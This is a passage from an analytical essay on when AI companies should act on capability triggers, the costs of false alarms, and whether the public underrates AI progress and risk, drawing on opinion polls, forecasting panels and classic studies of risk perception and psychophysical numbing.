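A trigger is of little use unless the company acts when a model reaches it. Anthropic's old research tests could rule out a dangerous ability but not prove one, so it was reasonable not to treat a pass as proof of danger. But a company could decide in advance that if a model passes such tests, it will delay the release until it has harder tests or ask outsiders to investigate. Pachocki proposed a trigger based on pretraining loss, which would be easy to state in advance but would miss abilities that come from reinforcement learning.

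Surveys can still help detect jumps if they ask better questions. METR recommends more respondents, neutral wording, and answer options that let people give any percentage or at least choose "very unlikely (<1%)". It would also help to ask the same people to compare the new model with a fixed old one, and to ask separately whether the new model could do a particular job.

### The cost of false alarms

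More sensitive triggers will also go off when a model isn't dangerous. In cybersecurity, a false alarm can keep a useful tool from people who would use it to fix software. Anthropic says Fable 5.1's filters block some harmless requests, although fewer than Fable 5's did at launch.

How sensitive a trigger should be depends on the costs of both mistakes. Let *p* be the probability that a model has crossed a threshold, *M* the harm from missing it, and *F* the cost of a false alarm. Stronger safeguards are worthwhile if:

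p × M > (1 − p) × F

If a miss is 20 times as harmful as a false alarm, the company should act whenever *p* is above 1/21, or about 5%. At 5%, 95 of every 100 alarms would be false, but avoiding five misses would still outweigh the harm of those false alarms. The survey about Opus 4.6 couldn't support such a decision, because its lowest answer covered everything from 0% to 50%.

It makes sense to act on weaker evidence when the response gives up less value. If a narrow filter loses a fifth as much value as withholding the whole model and prevents the same harm, the company should use it whenever *p* is above about 1%. Anthropic has taken a step in this direction in biology. It judged that Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 had not crossed the threshold for new weapons, but gave both models broader safeguards than it gave weaker models such as Opus 5.

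## Public perception of AI progress and risk

Companies set their own thresholds, but voters influence which precautions the law requires. If the public sees AI improve less than it really does, people may think it safer than it is and demand too little protection. The argument has three steps:

1. People see gains in AI capability as smaller than they are.
2. People judge how dangerous AI is by how capable it seems.
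3. People therefore underrate the danger.

*When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025), a survey of the Swedish public, warns that countries might invest too little in long-term safety if their people think transformative AI is unlikely.

Compression alone doesn't establish the conclusion, because it affects how large a gain people perceive, not the level they start from. Suppose a model's capability rises from 20 to 60 on some scale, but someone who found the first chatbots astonishing thinks it rose from 50 to 65. This person perceives less than half the gain but still overrates the model. METR's first trial showed that people can overrate AI.

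It is also hard to show that anyone underrates the danger, because nobody knows the true chance of an AI catastrophe. The first two steps are easier to test.

### Do people think AI progress is slow?

AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% of US adults surveyed said AI technology in the United States was developing too quickly, 8% said too slowly, and about a quarter said the pace was about right. The poll of 2,140 adults ran from 24 to 28 September 2026 and had a margin of error of 2.9 points.

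This result makes an extreme version of the first premise unlikely, since someone who thought AI was standing still probably wouldn't say it was moving too quickly. But "too quickly" compares the pace people perceive with the pace they want, so the question doesn't measure how much progress they see. A person who has noticed only modest gains may still find them too fast for the law or the job market. Among Democrats, 76% chose "too quickly", compared with 54% of Republicans. Both groups can use the same chatbots, so the gap probably reflects what they want more than what they have seen.

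Forecasts relate more closely to the first premise. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports predictions of AI's impact on society by 2040 from its panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The panellists made these predictions in summer 2025 and again in April and May 2026, using a ten-level scale on which credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10.

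| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average expected impact by 2040, asked in 2025 | 7.86 | 7.50 | 7.18 |
| The same question, asked in 2026 | 8.06 | 7.89 | 7.25 |
| Longest time horizon by the end of 2026, at 80% success | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year in which that horizon reaches 8 hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Expect AI to have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |

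Between the two surveys, AI improved a lot on both Epoch's index and METR's time horizon. The public had expected the least from AI and so should have been the most surprised, but it changed its forecast the least.

Compression could explain this, but so could a lack of exposure. Many people had never used the newest models, and people can't perceive an improvement they haven't seen, whether or not their scale is compressed. The changes were small in the other groups too, and 74% of all matched participants stayed within one level of their first forecast.

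The time horizon forecasts suggest that the public's view depends on what information it gets. The survey gave everyone the current figure of 1.5 hours, and all three groups then made similar predictions for the end of 2026. They disagreed about the more distant future. Taken together, the public's median answers imply that the horizon would double in about eight months and then take about seven years to double again. The experts' answers imply a sharp slowdown as well, to about three years per doubling. (These are group medians, so no single person need have held both views.)

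On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, already more than the public's median forecast for the end of the year. At METR's recent doubling time of 131 days, the horizon would reach 8 hours about six months later, rather than in 2037.

The public seems to expect less progress than experts do. In the panel's first three surveys, the public's median forecasts implied less progress than the experts' in 71% of cases. But exponential growth bias could lead people to make low forecasts even if they had judged every earlier model correctly.

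### Do people fear AI more when they think it is more capable?

The panel's answers fit poorly with the second premise. Experts and superforecasters expected more capable AI than the public did, but they were also more optimistic about its effects. The Forecasting Research Institute found the widest gaps in questions about how AI would affect people's thinking. For example, 58.3% of experts expected AI to make people better at difficult decisions, compared with 36.9% of the public.

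Surveys by the Pew Research Center show an even wider gap. Wiblin, a podcast host, interviewed Pew's Eileen Yam about surveys of more than 5,000 American adults and 1,000 AI experts. 56% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with only 17% of the public. On a similar question, 42% of the forecasting panel's public gave a positive answer, perhaps because many of them had already taken an active part in forecasting research.

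These comparisons don't refute the premise. Experts differ from the public in many ways besides how capable they think AI is. For example, 76% of Pew's experts expected to benefit from AI personally. A person can also expect AI to do good on the whole and still see a serious chance of disaster.

A more basic difficulty is that greater capability makes some dangers worse and others better. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025), an American survey, asked people how concerned they were about situations such as these:

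- an AI robot recommends their cancer treatment
- AI threatens their job
- AI-generated phone calls trick people into giving away credit card numbers.

Someone who thinks AI is incompetent has more reason to fear the cancer advice and less reason to fear for their job. The phone calls don't require a very advanced model. If a survey combines such worries into one score, compressed perception could raise or lower it.

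*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of earlier surveys, found that people worried mainly about jobs, privacy and loss of control. In one of those surveys, 12% feared catastrophic outcomes from advanced AI. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), a truck driver in Minnesota said he could picture self-driving trucks running day and night on the interstate. He can worry about that without noticing the difference between Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2.

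Knowledge of AI is also linked to expectations in mixed ways. In the Swedish survey, people who said they knew more about AI were less likely to belong to the most sceptical group, but they tended to expect uncontrollable superintelligence later than others. This second link was weak.

Some evidence does fit the second premise. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) compared American surveys from 2021 and 2023. In 2023, people attributed more of a mind to AI, felt more threatened by it, and expected sentient AI sooner. That survey took place about four months after the release of ChatGPT, so direct experience of a more capable system may have caused all three changes. However, AI had also received far more news coverage by then, and the two surveys used different people. Believing that a machine has feelings is also different from believing that it is capable.

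*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) analyses another American survey from 2023, which measured trust, perceived risk from AI and support for regulation among 1,099 people. Such data can show whether worried people want stricter rules, which is relevant to the consequences of complacency. They can't show whether impressive models make people worried.

An experiment could separate these influences. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) asked people for their views before and after they read one of five packets. Four packets described chatbots or recommendation systems, in language that did or didn't make them sound human. The fifth, called "Doomsday", contained articles about severe risks to society. This tests how people react to descriptions and warnings. To test the second premise, researchers would have to show some people a weak model's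 work and others a strong model's, ask how capable the model seemed, and then measure concern. Without such results, the second premise is mostly an assumption.

### Rare and common causes of death

People also misjudge the size of ordinary risks, and researchers can check these estimates against official statistics. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) asked 74 people to estimate how many Americans died each year from 41 causes. They told one group that about 50,000 people died in motor vehicle accidents and the other that about 1,000 died by electrocution. The table shows typical estimates (geometric means) for five of the other causes.

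| Cause | Actual deaths per year | Estimate by the group told about vehicle accidents | Estimate by the group told about electrocution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 | 88 |
| Tornado | 90 | 688 | 463 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 1,019 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 | 4,737 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 | 21,503 |

Both groups overestimated deaths from rare causes and underestimated deaths from common ones. The first group's estimates look severely compressed, since they implied that heart disease killed only 68 times as many people as botulism, when it actually killed 369,000 times as many.

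If people judged AI risks the same way, they would overestimate rare catastrophes and underestimate everyday harms such as bad medical advice. According to the complacency argument, people would instead underestimate catastrophes.

But the estimates may come from uncertainty rather than a compressed sense of risk. *Judgments of Risk Frequencies* (Hertwig, Pachur and Kurzenhäuser, 2005) describes a simpler possibility, that people know roughly how common each cause of death is but, being unsure, tend to guess towards the middle of the range. This raises their estimates for botulism and lowers them for heart disease. The explanation fitted people's choices about as well as another, that they count the deaths they can remember among friends and relatives. In the terms used for AI ratings, guessing towards the middle when unsure is closer to limited discrimination than to compression.

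Lichtenstein and colleagues found that when people judged how many times more common one cause of death was than another, they tended to underestimate ratios above 50 to 1. They didn't do so when they compared how often words appear in English, perhaps because everyone encounters many more words than deaths. Someone who uses AI every day might likewise judge its strengths and faults on a less compressed scale than someone who only reads about it, but this is only a guess, since nobody in these experiments judged AI.

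Lichtenstein and colleagues also concluded that people overestimate dramatic causes of death, such as homicide and floods, because newspapers report them often. The finding suggests that sensational stories about AI would make the public too afraid, but it has not held up well. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, compared the original data with similar studies from Germany and Switzerland. The media overreported dramatic causes in all three countries, but only the original participants overestimated them. Across the three studies, people's estimates followed the deaths they knew of in their own social circles, not media coverage.

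If people also judge AI's dangers by the experiences of people they know, they may neglect dangers that have not happened yet. Many people know someone who worries about losing work to AI, but hardly anyone knows a victim of an AI-designed weapon. This could make the public complacent about catastrophes even if it perceived every capability gain correctly.

The analogy is limited because deaths from stroke are frequent and officials count them, while an AI catastrophe would be unprecedented. Pachur also cautions that the media may affect how worried people are, even if it doesn't affect their estimates of how often something happens.

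### Large numbers of lives

People may also fail to respond to the scale of a disaster. In *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1997) asked students about sending a water-purification plane to refugee camps in Zaire. The plane would keep about 1,500 sick people alive each day, whatever the camp's size. On a scale from 0 to 8, the students rated its benefit at 6.46 for camps of 11,000 people but only 4.54 for camps of 250,000. They would have sent it to the small camps 93% of the time and to the large ones 59% of the time. These figures exclude students who thought the plane would save more lives in a small camp.

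Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues compare this effect to Weber's law and call it *psychophysical numbing*. They also cite an experiment on wars in which perceived size followed a power law with an exponent of 0.32, so ten times as many deaths would seem only about twice as bad. When the researchers in that experiment gave the same totals as deaths per day, the exponent rose to 0.99 and the compression almost disappeared.

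*Valuing life* goes further and argues that concern may fall as the number of victims grows, because people come to see the victims as statistics rather than individuals. It applies this idea to nuclear weapons.

If numbing applies to AI, a warning of a billion deaths would alarm people hardly more than a warning of a million. People could then underestimate the stakes even if they judged the models' abilities perfectly. A warning might work better if it described the harm in smaller units, as giving deaths per day did for wars.

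However, the effect depends on how researchers ask the question. In another of the 1997 experiments, students decided how many lives a treatment must save each year to deserve $10 million. Most set a higher minimum for deadlier diseases, and their median was 9,000 lives for a disease that killed 15,000 people a year and 100,000 for one that killed 290,000. But when the students ranked three treatments after seeing how many lives each would save, more than 60% ranked them by lives saved. Comparing the options directly helped, as it did with speech recordings and chatbots.

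Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Numbing or sensitization?*, repeated two of the experiments with 4,799 people in total. They confirmed the water plane result twice. In the other experiment, participants had originally preferred to save 4,500 people in a small camp over 4,500 in a large one, but participants in three repeats showed the opposite preference.

Even if the effect is reliable, it wouldn't apply directly to human extinction. The students valued saving a large share of the people at risk, so people should value preventing extinction very highly, since it saves everyone. In the experiments' scenarios, people would also certainly die without help, while the main disagreement about AI is whether the disaster would happen at all.

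### The warnings of September 2026

In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026) describes a surge in public attention to AI risk. Ortutay and Sanders report that even leaders of the companies building the most advanced AI were calling for a slowdown, while President Trump opposed one because he feared China would gain an advantage.

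This sequence suggests that people respond more to what insiders say than to what they see AI do. The public participants in the forecasting panel had barely changed their expectations by May, after months of rapid improvement in AI. A resignation and a few public statements then drew wide attention within weeks.

The evidence for this is weak. People may read about a warning and dismiss it, so attention doesn't necessarily mean concern. Anthropic also released new models in September, so the warnings weren't the only news about AI. The AP-NORC poll took place after the warnings began, and one poll can't show whether opinion had changed. People already felt more threatened by AI in 2023 than in 2021, and few of the Americans in Pew's survey expected it to do the country good, so some of the public's unease was older than the warnings.

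Political loyalty may affect how people receive such warnings. Republicans were less likely than Democrats to say AI development is too fast, which fits Trump's opposition to a slowdown. But 54% of Republicans did say so, and about eight in ten adults of all parties considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. People can say this without giving anything up, so it doesn't show how much they would sacrifice for safety.

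To separate the effect of testimony from the effect of capability, pollsters would need to ask the same people the same questions every month. They could then compare how answers change after major releases with how they change after resignations and warnings. It would help to ask separately how much AI has improved, how dangerous it is, and whether its pace is right, because the single question about pace mixes all three.

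Testimony is also hard to separate from capability because insiders base their warnings partly on models the public can't use, such as the one Anthropic kept internal in August. Someone who has tried only a free chatbot but believes such a warning is still responding to secondhand evidence of capability. If the public relies on insiders, its compressed impressions may do little harm, but if insiders overlook a jump, the public could miss it too.
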